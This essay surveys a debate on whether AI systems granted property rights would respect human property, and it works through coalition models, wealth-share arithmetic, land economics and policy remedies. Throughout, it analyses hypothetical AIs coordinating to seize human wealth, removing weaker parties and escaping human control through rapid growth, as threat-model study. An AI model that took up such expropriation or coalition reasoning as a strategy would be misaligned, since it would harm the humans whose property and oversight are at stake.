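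A rough calculation shows how large that damage would have to be. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs can take the humans' share without a fight and divide it in proportion to what each already has, but doing so adds *q* to each AI's chance of later losing everything. Before the seizure, AIs together hold 1 − *h*. Afterwards they hold everything, but can expect to keep only 1 − *q* of it on average. Taking human property therefore pays only if

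*q* < *h*.

If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, an added risk to AIs of just over one percentage point is enough to protect them, but if they own 40 percent, the added risk has to exceed 40 points. Assadi's argument is quite strong for humans who own very little, because AIs would be risking a lot to gain almost nothing. Humans would be in the most danger while they still owned a large share of wealth but could no longer defend it.

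The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that if AIs are allowed to own property and humans don't lose their wealth quickly enough by other means, AIs will eventually coordinate to take that wealth while still respecting one another's property.

Human resistance would make taking human property less worthwhile for AIs. Assadi notes that insurgents often do serious damage to much stronger opponents, and humans might destroy things that AIs value. Filan replies that richer AIs would have more for humans to destroy, but might also be much better at guarding it. Seizing a human share of 1 percent would leave AIs poorer if the fight destroyed 2 percent of all wealth, whether or not they feared that their own property would be seized next.

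Even so, *q* could be small, because an AI will worry about its own property only if it sees the humans' loss as a precedent that could apply to AIs.

### A line around the unproductive

Filan's main objection is that AIs could take everything from humans without giving any working AI reason to feel threatened. Humans would be producing nothing, while even the least capable working AI would be producing something, so the AIs could clearly separate the two groups.

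Assadi argues that working AIs should oppose a rule that lets others take property from anyone who has stopped working, because the rule would eventually apply to them too. More capable systems will in time replace the AIs that are useful now, which will then live on their savings as humans do. A forty-year-old worker should oppose confiscating pensions for the same reason.

This reply works only if AIs keep becoming obsolete. Filan suggests that progress might end when nobody can get any more useful thinking out of a given amount of matter. Assadi answers that the economy could keep changing even then, because fashions and ways of organising companies change, and the AI best suited to one fashion may not suit the next. A more serious difficulty is that an AI might be able to upgrade itself and stay useful indefinitely. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan thinks this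 would be harder, since engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade and can record how they trained them, whereas brains didn't evolve to be easy to upgrade.

Assadi seems right about AIs that want to keep savings beyond their working lives, but whether AIs will want this is an open question. As Assadi accepts, a developer has little reason to build an AI that looks forward to retirement. An AI that would happily hand its assets to its successor also has no reason to fear obsolescence.

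### A line around humans

AIs could instead adopt a rule of taking property only from humans. This rule wouldn't threaten an AI that became obsolete, because it would still be an AI. People can apparently distinguish an attack on one class of owner from an attack on property in general. Under coverture, which gave husbands control of their wives' property, men's own property stayed secure for centuries because no man expected to become a wife. Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries didn't stop other landowners from farming either.

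Assadi replies that the world can be divided into two camps in many ways, and that most of these divisions never lead to war. AIs might side with some humans against other groups of humans and AIs, or divide among themselves. He thinks a split between humans and AIs is more likely if humans deny AIs any rights. Some slave revolts led to indiscriminate killing of free people. Rebels in Rome's Third Servile War crucified captured citizens, and Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

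The strongest point in his reply is probably that letting only humans own property makes an owner's kind of mind a normal legal test for ownership. If AIs later gained the power to write the rules, they could keep that test and use it to bar humans from owning property. Utah and Tennessee have already written such a distinction into law.

Roko, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AIs become dominant through a long and peaceful transition, they will struggle to say where legitimate ownership ends. Suppose a human sold a building to an AI, which then borrowed against it from a bank owned jointly by humans and AIs. If the human never had a valid title, the AI's title and the bank's claim on the building are both doubtful. Taking everything from humans would mean sorting through millions of such transactions, and every AI would have an interest in the outcome.

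AIs could avoid some of this by confiscating only what humans owned on a particular day and leaving all past sales valid. The mixed bank would still be a problem, though its register would show which shares humans held. The registers that would let humans enforce a cap on AI ownership therefore carry a risk, because they would also show AIs which owners were human.

The continuity argument is therefore strongest when humans and AIs own many things together and the records don't distinguish human owners from AI owners. It gives little reason to expect that AIs would leave alone a field that a human owns outright.

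### The ice-cream seller and the pig

Another rule would reserve property for entities that are very good at coordinating. Humans seldom bargain with animals, and AIs might treat humans the same way. Assadi draws on the researcher Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. If ants could understand an offer, people would pay them to clean the inside of pipes. AIs can talk to humans, so this barrier doesn't apply to them.

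Filan suspects that humans couldn't understand some forms of cooperation any better than ants understand a company. Language and trade gave humans an enormous advantage over other animals, and it would be a strange coincidence if no further step of that size were possible. One such step might be for AIs to run accurate simulations of one another before agreeing to a deal.

Assadi argues that if both sides start within the same property system, the less sophisticated one can keep the rights it does understand. For example, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though he may never understand Amazon's software or corporate structure.

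But the ice-cream seller is protected by a state that Amazon doesn't control. That state would punish the theft, and the seller can vote for the people who run it, so the seller doesn't have to rely on Amazon's fear that its own property would be taken next. Humans would be in a comparable position only if some authority had power over the most powerful AIs. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another, which could work, but only if the AIs doing the policing aimed to protect humans.

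Filan also raises the case of pigs, which can't understand contracts but clearly don't want anyone to kill them. If fear of setting a bad precedent were a strong motive, people who expect powerful AIs might stop eating pigs in the hope that AIs would treat humans better. Filan thinks vegetarianism is more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but most of them still eat meat. Assadi replies that animals don't respect any rule against killing, so there is no mutual arrangement for humans to break, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them. His first answer is reasonable. The second doesn't apply to people who work on AI risk, and their behaviour suggests that a distant worry about precedent is a weak motive when it conflicts with an immediate benefit.

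### Could weaker AIs stop it?

Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Assadi argues that they would still need weaker AIs. In an example he and Filan discuss, the strongest AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40 percent, and humans do no work. If the strongest AIs took human property, the weaker ones might strike, or demand more pay for the risk that their property would be taken next.

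Filan objects that the strong AIs could take the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of themselves. This makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for humans, since a state that conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of its own best workers. Assadi answers that computers are easier to destroy than land. Weaker AIs that expected an attack could wreck their own data centre and leave nothing worth taking. Small, cheap AIs may also remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to build more of them anyway.

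Suppose the strong AIs gain 10 a year from trading with the weaker ones, and taking human property would bring them another 5 a year. If the weaker AIs would respond with a permanent strike, the strong AIs would lose 10 to gain 5, so they would leave human property alone. But suppose they could also seize the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run copies of themselves, which would produce 50 a year if all the computers survived the attack. If only a fraction *f* survived, the strong AIs would gain 50*f* + 5 a year and lose 10, so they would gain overall whenever more than a tenth of the computers survived.

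A strike can protect humans if the strong AIs can't defeat the strikers, but otherwise the threat of one may only lead them to attack everyone at once. The outcome depends on which groups have the power to remove others, and on whether the winners would then attack each other.

### Coalitions that hold together

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), which models politics without strong institutions, where nobody can make a binding promise. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half the power in the current group can permanently remove the rest. Each party wants above all to survive. If it survives, it wants the other survivors to have as little power as possible, because its share of the spoils equals its share of the survivors' total power.

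A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup both has the power to remove the rest and would itself hold together afterwards. In the model, the self-enforcing coalition with the least total power among those able to remove everyone else does so. If no such coalition exists, everyone stays.

Here are four cases with humans and AIs. The numbers are illustrations and not estimates.

| Power of humans | Power of each AI | Who remains |
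|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | Everyone |
| 1 | 6, 8 and 10 | The three AIs |
| 3 | 6, 8 and 10 | Humans and the AIs with 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | The two AIs |

Suppose humans have 3 units of power and two AIs have 4 and 5, so that any two parties can remove the third. If the AIs removed the humans, the AI with 5 would have more than half of the remaining 9 units and would then remove its partner. The AI with 4 foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker party in any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three parties stay.

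Humans with a power of 1 are much worse off when they face AIs with powers of 6, 8 and 10. The AIs have 24 of the 25 units, so they can remove the humans. The AIs can then live together safely, because none of them has more than half of the remaining 24 units, and if two removed the third, the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore has a reason not to join in. Requiring a nine-tenths majority wouldn't help the humans, since the AIs have 96 percent of the power.

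These cases differ in whether the AIs need humans to keep the peace among themselves. With AIs of 4 and 5, the humans stop the stronger AI from removing the weaker one. With AIs of 6, 8 and 10, each AI helps keep the other two in check, so the humans are unnecessary. A variety of AIs with different abilities makes it harder for one AI to take everything, but it can also let the AIs maintain a balance of power without humans. This is a problem for Assadi, who expects such variety to make humans safer.

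With 3 units of power instead of 1, the humans survive. Together with the AIs that have 6 and 8, they now hold 17 of the 27 units, enough to remove the strongest AI. This coalition can also hold together afterwards, because its strongest member has 8 units, less than half of the 17. An AI would therefore need to be very sure of its estimates of each party's power before joining an attack on humans.

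Exact ties in power also matter, because AIs can be copies of one another. If two AIs each have a power of 5, neither can remove the other, so they can take the humans' property without fearing that one will then remove the other. They would have to worry about this if one were slightly stronger.

The model leaves out most of what Assadi relies on, because it assumes that power never changes, that everybody knows how much power everyone has, and that removing someone doesn't reduce production. Suppose instead that the AIs with 6 and 8 units of power think the strongest may soon grow from 10 to 15. If the humans are gone, the strongest will then have 15 of 29 units and can remove both weaker AIs. If the humans remain with their one unit, it will have exactly half of 30, which isn't enough. The weaker AIs therefore have a reason to keep the humans. But if the strongest AI grows to 16, it will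 have a majority even with the humans there, so one unit of human power matters only when the balance is very close.

Uncertainty about future power probably protects human property more than humans' own strength does. Roko describes firm property rights as an equilibrium among many parties who can't predict how power will shift, as long as they are averse to risk or gain from investing and trading. A cautious AI that doesn't know whether it will be the strongest or the weakest in ten years might want everyone's property protected, but it would care much less about a rule that protected only humans.

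### Is property anything more than power?

Several writers on AI risk think it is a mistake to assume that AI owners would respect human property. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest, compares expecting a superintelligence to respect human titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to last indefinitely once superintelligence exists, and questions whether humans would remain in control or even survive.

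*On Owning Galaxies* (Simon Lermen, 2026) makes the fullest case against expecting shares in AI companies to make people fantastically rich after AI surpasses humans. Lermen argues that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it. A chief executive with a superintelligent AI that obeyed only him would hardly resign because the board presented a document requiring it. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably persuade humans to sign everything away.

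The Aztec example is mixed. Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because they made the country easier to rule, and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. But these people were useful to the conquerors, and Assadi's rentiers might not be useful to AI owners.

Power alone doesn't explain property, because power usually depends on many people acting together. A government can confiscate a house only if police officers, clerks and judges do their part, and each acts partly on what they expect the others to do. A focal point can restrain the powerful when they are numerous and uncertain about one another, but not a single AI that needs nobody's help. Assadi agrees that property rights offer little protection against such a system.

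Lermen argues separately that if there are many AIs, they might well respect one another's property, since that often takes fewer resources than fighting, but humans wouldn't be parties to the agreement. The coalition model produces this result when the AIs have powers of 6, 8 and 10. This objection is stronger than the one about power because it can hold even if AIs need property, as long as their agreement doesn't cover human titles.

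The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that property could also survive because an AI might be trained to follow a published set of rules, including obedience to the law. Changing those rules to benefit one person would require the cooperation of researchers, shareholders and officials, many of whom own property themselves. The old economy could then continue into the new one, partly because nobody had time to replace it. Lermen doubts that rules written for chatbots will control a superintelligence, or that training an AI on them will make it want to follow them.

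Alexander's argument depends on developers making AIs follow their rules. If they fail, he expects nobody to get anything. Assadi is unusual in thinking that human property could survive among AIs that don't care about humans, so his argument would be more valuable than Alexander's if it were sound.

### How well could AIs coordinate?

To replace human property law without starting a general scramble for assets, AIs would have to agree on a new rule and trust one another not to go further. Assadi points out that even perfectly rational parties may be unable to reveal their strength without weakening themselves, or to bind their future selves. Powell's account of war centers on the second obstacle. Greater rationality, which some people expect to make agreement easy for AIs, would therefore not remove these obstacles by itself.

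AIs might try to overcome these obstacles by reading one another's code. Assadi doubts that this would be enough, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to predict even for someone who can see all its parameters. Rivals could also jointly build a treaty bot, an AI that enforces an agreement between them, but one side might hide a back door in it that a less capable side might not detect. A third proposal is acausal coordination, in which parties cooperate without communicating because each can predict how the other reasons. Assadi accepts that accurate simulations could help parties deal with each other, but doubts that anyone can bargain with a stranger they know nothing about.

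These obstacles apply mainly to AIs with different goals. If most of the powerful AIs were copies with the same goal, they wouldn't need property to settle disputes among themselves.

Human property could also be at risk if AIs coordinate poorly. Filan suggests that each AI might have a small chance, such as 0.5 percent, of trying to expropriate someone, and that the first success would give the others less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39 percent, and with 500 it is about 92 percent. Most attempts might fail, particularly if other AIs intervened to protect the property system. Humans would therefore want AIs that coordinate well enough to punish a thief but not well enough to agree to rob humans. It is hard to see why AI abilities would settle in that range.

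### How fast would AIs have to arrive?

Assadi thinks gradual change would do much to protect humans. In Tasmania, British colonists suddenly met people who had never been part of their property system. AIs that spend decades working for, trading with and borrowing from humans would already share a property system with them.

He expects a gradual transition because AI abilities are uneven. When he last edited his essay, in January 2026, the best systems could beat nearly all professional programmers in contests but struggled to book a flight. As long as AIs lack some human skills, there is no single moment when they go from being too primitive to join the economy to too advanced to need it.

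The main threat to this picture is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on a number *r*. Every time the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Better software also lets the same chips do more research. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, the time needed for each doubling of efficiency is the time for the previous one multiplied by

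2^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next two take about 4.2 and 3 months, so progress accelerates until it reaches some other limit. If *r* is 0.5, the next two take 12 and 24 months, so progress slows.

The evidence on *r* is poor. Estimates are typically below 1 for crop yields but range from 2.5 to 5 for semiconductors. Assadi puts the chance that *r* has recently been above 1 for AI at about 50 percent. But recent progress also relied on more chips and more data, and neither would grow much during a sudden explosion. AIs can discover facts about chess, but not geography, just by thinking. He therefore gives an explosion a 5 to 10 percent chance.

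The low figure depends mostly on that last step. To get from about 50 percent to 10 percent or less, a fixed supply of chips and data would have to prevent an explosion in at least four out of five cases where *r* would otherwise be high enough. Assadi gives good reasons to expect some such effect but does not measure its size, so a considerably higher estimate would also be reasonable.

Even without an explosion, there may be too little time for gradual integration, because legal change is slow. American states took about eighty years to give married women property rights, and no legislature has yet let an AI own anything. A long period of working together doesn't help much if AIs own nothing during it. An AI that runs a company for human shareholders has no title of its own to lose. If the law stopped recognising the shareholders' titles, the AI might keep control of the company without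 answering to anyone. Gradual integration in which only humans can own property could therefore give AIs a reason to want human property rights to disappear.

### Assadi's estimates

Filan asked Assadi how likely a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement would be if AIs had property rights. Assadi said 5 to 10 percent, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He gave these numbers on the spot, and they are best read as a summary of his views. By his estimates, property rights would roughly halve the danger, a large effect for one legal reform, but a considerable risk would remain.

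Most of the remaining risk in Assadi's estimate comes from one AI, or a closely coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. He considers a single fast-growing AI the worst case. He worries less about a single AI that pulls ahead slowly, or twenty that advance quickly together, but considers both worse than a gradual transition with many AIs. Since property rights do little against the worst case, anyone who thinks it much more likely than Assadi does should expect more danger under his proposal. The coalition model gives a second reason for a higher estimate, because it shows how, even without explosive growth, several AIs of similar power could take human property at little risk to themselves.

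Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them. He argues only that AIs would have good reasons not to take everything humans own. Other owners' fear of being next protects humans less against smaller losses. A government of AIs that took a tenth of every human fortune would alarm other owners much less than one that took all of it, especially if it used a tax that applied to AIs as well.

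## How humans could keep their titles and lose their share

Humans could keep everything they own today and still be largely excluded from the economy. Courts would honour every title, but humans would come to hold a negligible share of wealth or influence, or could no longer afford essentials such as land and energy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual" economy of this kind, in which AIs respect human property and both sides accumulate capital, but the human share shrinks towards zero. Fear of losing their own property next would give AIs no reason to prevent this, because no one's property is being taken.

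### How quickly a share can shrink

Suppose humans own 99 percent of all wealth and AIs own 1 percent. AI wealth grows by 8 percent a year, and human wealth grows by 5 percent a year after humans have paid for what they consume. The number of years until the two sides own equal amounts is

ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.05) ≈ 163.

Suppose AI agents start with 1 percent of all wealth and humans own the rest. If AI wealth grows by 8 percent a year and human wealth by 5 percent, the shares are equal after about 163 years. After another 163 years, humans own 1 percent. If AI wealth instead grows by 30 percent a year and human wealth by 20 percent, the shares are equal after about 57 years.

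Humans get richer throughout this example. At 5 percent a year, their wealth multiplies about 2,800 times in 163 years, although actual growth rates wouldn't stay constant for so long. The amount of wealth matters for buying goods such as medicine, because factories can make more of them, while the share matters for buying things such as coastline, whose supply can hardly grow. If the price of land rises in step with total wealth, the amount of land humans can afford depends only on their share. A family that started with savings but no land could buy half as much land after 163 years as at the start, and about a hundredth as much after 326.

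### Why AI wealth might grow faster

The simplest reason is that AIs could save more. If humans and AIs both earn 8 percent on their investments, but humans spend 3 percent of their wealth each year and AIs reinvest everything, the gap in the example would arise even if they were equally skilled investors. Humans who no longer work would live on income from their assets, so they would have to spend some of it. AIs need electricity and chips, but much of that spending also makes them more productive.

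AIs might also earn wages when humans no longer can. Even an AI that can't own anything might get something like a salary. Arbel and colleagues note that the human owner of a successful A-corp might rationally let its AIs use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Wages matter most at the beginning, when AIs own little. If AIs in the first example also saved wages equal to 1 percent of all wealth each year, AIs and humans would hold equal shares after about 42 years instead of 163. In the United States today, 1 percent of all wealth is roughly a tenth of all wages paid in a year.

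A third reason is that humans may lack access to the best investments. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Most people can't buy shares in these firms, and outsiders find it hard to judge what a firm's secret technology is worth. An AI that had helped develop the technology would know much more about its value than a human saver would.

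### Competition for land and energy

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, the economist Anton Korinek (2019) models humans and AIs as separate economic actors that both supply labour and use resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. He draws a comparison with horses, which worked alongside humans for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. Horses owned no fields, so they had nothing to live on once nobody needed their labour.

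The simplest version of the model appears in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. Output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α).

*T* is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. *L_h* and *L_m* are the numbers of humans and machines, *A_h* and *A_m* are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed resource. Each population grows when its members get more than they need to maintain themselves and shrinks when they get less.

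Suppose landowners get half of output, a human and an AI each need 100 a year for upkeep, and an AI does the work of four humans. The number of AIs rises until their income just covers their upkeep, before the human population has had time to change.

| | Human wage | Land income per human | Income of a human with an average holding of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AIs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AIs work, and humans own all the land | 25 | 100 | 125 |
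| AIs work and own all the land | 12 | 206, all of it paid to AIs | 12 |

When AIs arrive, they compete with humans for work, which halves wages. They also need land, so rents double. A human who owns an average amount of land gains 25 units of income, while one who owns no land loses half her income. If AIs own the land, they spend the rent on running more AIs, which pushes human wages down further.

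In Korinek's model, human wages and the human population fall towards zero as AIs keep improving, unless humans keep all the scarce resources, AIs have no use for the resources humans need, or AIs depend on something only human labour can produce. Korinek describes the first condition as "no 'property rights'" for AIs, but adds that AIs could instead be "emancipated but broke", meaning that they would be free and keep their wages while humans collected all the rent. A property regime that let AIs own anything except land and energy might therefore be enough to meet the first condition.

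Without such a rule, AIs could simply buy the land. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, mentions that AIs could lawfully accumulate resources by being more productive and more patient than humans. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, explain why humans would be tempted to sell. Suppose a field earns its human owner 1,000 a year. If she discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the field is worth 20,000 to her. An AI that could earn 3,000 a year from it and discounts the future by 3 percent would pay up to 100,000. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that humanity may need to limit such sales, creating a kind of human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AIs.

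At 60,000, the owner gets three times what the field was worth to her, so the sale itself doesn't make her poorer. She loses if she spends the money or if land prices rise faster than her investments. Her grandchildren lose if they inherit neither the field nor the money. A ban on selling would protect them but deny her a very good price.

It's unclear how soon land or energy will be scarce enough for this to matter. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 percent of world income, far below the half in the example, with few signs of a rise. They expect that share to approach 100 percent only once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Korinek and Stiglitz add that humans use only about 0.1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. For several decades, falling wages will probably be a bigger threat to humans without assets than a shortage of land, though electricity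 near data centres could become expensive much sooner.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares humans who hope to live off AI labour with Europe's aristocrats just before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, dominated politics and could have paid for the factories. Within one or two centuries, they had become minor or irrelevant.

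According to Millidge, the landlords owned the wrong kind of capital. Farmland was a safe investment, but factories and railways earned far more. Buying a little of everything wouldn't have solved the problem, because much of the growth came from new firms that started with small loans and grew from their own profits, without selling shares to outsiders. Landlords knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to capture nearly all of it, but they couldn't tell what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept most of the gain. AIs that understood their businesses better than human investors did could build up wealth in the same way.

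Millidge argues that humans would have to capture all the new value to keep their share, since losing even 1 percent of it each round would keep diluting them. This is true, but the speed of the decline depends heavily on how much they lose. Suppose total wealth doubles in each round, and humans keep 99 percent of the gains on what they own. Their share takes about 138 doublings to fall by half. If they keep only 50 percent of the gains, their share falls to about 1 percent after 16 doublings. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, which would make the decline quick.

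British history partly supports this story. Farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 and makes up a tiny part of it now, mainly because people built so much else. But landowners did well for longer than this comparison implies. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that they made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Some had coal under their fields, and others owned land that cities grew on. Their fortunes declined when cheap American grain lowered farm rents in the late nineteenth century.

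Voters caused much of the remaining loss. After Parliament had extended the vote to most men, it introduced a graduated tax on estates at death in 1894, with a top rate of 8 percent. The top rate reached 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. After the House of Lords rejected a budget with new land taxes in 1909, it lost most of its power to block laws within two years. The aristocrats' titles remained valid throughout, but they had to sell a lot of land to pay the taxes.

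One reader commenting on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the forum version of Millidge's essay, objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that this average counts only the surviving families, since revolutions and land reforms ruined many noble families outside Britain. Nobody in the exchange had figures for the whole class. The comparison shows that owning nearly everything at first doesn't guarantee a large share later, but the British case suggests that owners who hold the right assets can stay ahead for several generations.

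### Would today's owners keep their share?

Trammell and Patel reach almost the opposite conclusion. Once AI can fully replace labour, they expect nearly everything to belong eventually to the people who are richest at the transition, or to the heirs who save most and invest best. In the past, when capital grew too fast, returns fell and wages rose, because a workshop gains little from buying a third hammer for every worker. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20 and 40 percent. If robots can use the hammers, capital stays useful however much of it there is, and its share rises to 100 percent.

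Nobody makes a new fortune in this economy because the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody already owns. This is the main difference from Millidge's account, in which entrepreneurs keep some of what they make. A reader of Millidge's essay argues that if aristocrats had owned some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had worked only to enrich them, industrialisation wouldn't have reduced the aristocrats' share.

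The disagreement is therefore partly about the property regime. If only humans can own property and AIs reliably serve their owners, wealth cannot pass to AIs. If AIs can own what they earn, Millidge's account seems closer to the truth. A humans-only regime wouldn't be enough to protect humans' share if the AIs managing companies had goals of their own.

Most humans could still lose their share in Trammell and Patel's economy, but they would lose it to other humans. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Poorer families often hold their wealth in a house, and Trammell and Patel expect houses to gain little value from automation. They think that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle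 at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person gets all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

The transition itself could widen these gaps. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour, with a parameter for how strongly control depends on wealth. Someone twice as rich as another person would get twice as much AI labour if control were proportional to wealth, and four times as much if it were proportional to the square of wealth. The human share as a whole can therefore be large while billions of people have almost nothing.

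### Losing property under rules that apply to everyone

Humans with a small share of wealth might still protect themselves through the vote, which Arbel and colleagues expect them to keep. Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive after human labour loses its value, partly because people might still be able to cause serious damage. A reader of their essay replies that engineered diseases threaten humans much more than they threaten a state run on computers, and that a government facing such threats would have a reason to want fewer humans free to make them. This seems right, so the vote is safer if it rests on law and human control of the courts and police than on a threat of violence.

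If AIs gained a majority in the legislature, they could reduce human holdings through ordinary taxes. Suppose a field earns its human owner 1,000 a year but could earn an AI 3,000, and every owner pays a yearly tax of 2 percent of market value. An AI that wants a 3 percent return after tax would pay 60,000 for the field, so the human owes 1,200 a year in tax, 200 more than the field earns, and will probably sell. Elderly homeowners in expensive cities face the same problem today.

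Under company law, issuing new shares can dilute a shareholder's stake. Suppose a human owns 100 of the 1,000 shares in a company worth $1 million, so her holding is worth $100,000. The AI directors then sell 1,000 new shares to AI investors at $500 each, half their value. The company is now worth $1.5 million. She still has full title to her 100 shares, but they are worth only $75,000 and carry 5 percent of the votes instead of 10. British law normally gives existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares that a company sells for cash, but this helps only those who can afford them.

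Rules can also require skills that humans lack. A legislature might require the owner of a power station to pass a safety test designed for AIs, or give shareholders one second to respond to a proposal before they lose their vote on it. Such a rule could have a sensible purpose and never mention humans. The literacy tests that kept many black Americans from voting also formally applied to everyone. Human owners could hire AIs to meet the requirements, but they would have to pay fees permanently and depend on advisers whose work they couldn't check.

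### When a tax takes property

Every tax takes money without each payer's consent, so defining expropriation to include all taxes would be useless. One test is how much of the title's value remains after the tax. The 2 percent land tax forces the human to sell, but she gets 60,000. If the tax were 3,000 a year, even the AI could earn nothing from the field after tax, so the field would have no market value. She would still have legal title, but the state would have taken all of its value.

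In 1995, Germany's constitutional court suggested that the total tax on an asset, including income tax, should leave the owner with about half of what the asset normally yields. In 2006, it declined to treat this as a general limit. Courts find it hard to say at what rate taxation becomes confiscation, and judges under an AI majority would have the same latitude to decide.

The other test is who pays the tax and who benefits from it. A heavy tax that falls on all owners and pays for hospitals is different from a light one that falls only on humans and pays for AI research. If humans in the first compounding example paid a yearly tax of 2 percent of their wealth, while AIs were exempt and the revenue added to neither side's wealth, the shares would be equal after about 97 years instead of 163. Such a tax seems to be partial expropriation, whatever its legal name. A general tax that pays only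 for things AIs want is a harder case, and probably a more likely one, because its defenders could truthfully say that it treats every owner alike.

### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

In a comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that humans will probably lose most of their relative wealth and influence even under strict regulation, and that this need not be a bad outcome if it happens peacefully. Aristocrats could have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution to preserve the power of their class, but many of them gained individually from industry or became industrialists. Barnett thinks individual humans could likewise prosper while humanity's share fell. Parents don't usually regard it as a disaster that their children will one day run the world, and he thinks sophisticated AIs may deserve the same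 attitude on moral grounds.

One reader asks Barnett whether this is "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". If people change their values to favour whoever ends up in charge, they can approve of any outcome, so their approval is no evidence that the outcome is good. The reader also doubts that AIs would show concern for humans in return, especially if humans seemed not to care.

Barnett's point about individuals is strong for goods that an economy can keep producing. A person with a tiny share of a vast economy may live far better than a rich person does today, as Millidge also expects. The point is weaker for land and political influence, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It also assumes that the decline in humans' share stays peaceful after they can no longer resist a change of policy. People who accept the moral argument could still want humans to keep enough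 property and influence to insure against being wrong about what AIs are like.

### Remedies that depend on timing

Some protections work only if humans adopt them while they still own most things.

| Remedy | Adopted early | Adopted late |
|---|---|---|
| AI company shares for everyone | Humans redistribute shares among themselves | Humans must buy or take shares from AIs |
| Public investment fund | A modest sum buys a large stake | The same sum buys a very small one |
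| Ban on selling land to AIs | Most land is still in human hands | AIs already own much of it |
| Constitutional limits | Humans can write them alone | AIs may be able to block them |
| Cap on AI holdings | AIs lose future purchases | AIs lose property they already own |
| Tax on AI wealth | Raises little, because AIs own little | Could raise a lot, if humans still set taxes |

Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in capital, which economists call universal basic capital. They argue that people must not be able to sell their stakes, because otherwise some would sell, others would accumulate, and the benefit would disappear. The stakes grow automatically with the economy, whereas a cash income needs a rule to raise it. Taxing capital and paying out the proceeds could equalise incomes just as well, but it leaves ownership concentrated and gives the owners a reason to lobby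 against the tax. Growiec and colleagues are sceptical of taxes on the use of AI software because they expect most income eventually to go to the owners of scarce hardware, such as computers and robots.

A public fund can hold the assets instead. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, roughly its expected return after inflation. Spending at that rate preserves the fund's purchasing power, but not its share of the world's wealth. In the first example, a fund that earned 8 percent and paid out 3 would grow by 5 percent, the same rate as the households it was meant to help. To keep its share, it would have to pay out less or receive new money.

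Taxes are the most flexible remedy. Suppose a government taxed AI wealth each year and gave the money to humans, who saved it. If AI wealth grew at 8 percent a year and human wealth at 5 percent, keeping humans at half of all wealth would take an annual tax of about 1.5 percent of AI wealth. Keeping them at 10 percent would take 0.3 percent, and keeping them at 1 percent would take 0.03 percent. Preserving a small share would cost AIs very little, so there is reason to hope they would agree to it. Restoring a lost share would cost them far more, since raising humans from 1 percent back to half would take about half of everything AIs owned.

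But Trammell and Patel expect fast growth to make capital harder to tax. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the other country and earns 5 percent a year, her holding there takes around a decade to become twice the size of the other. At 100 percent a year, it takes one year. A country that attracted enough of this investment could outgrow all the others and ignore their sanctions. Countries would therefore need an agreement before growth became that fast.

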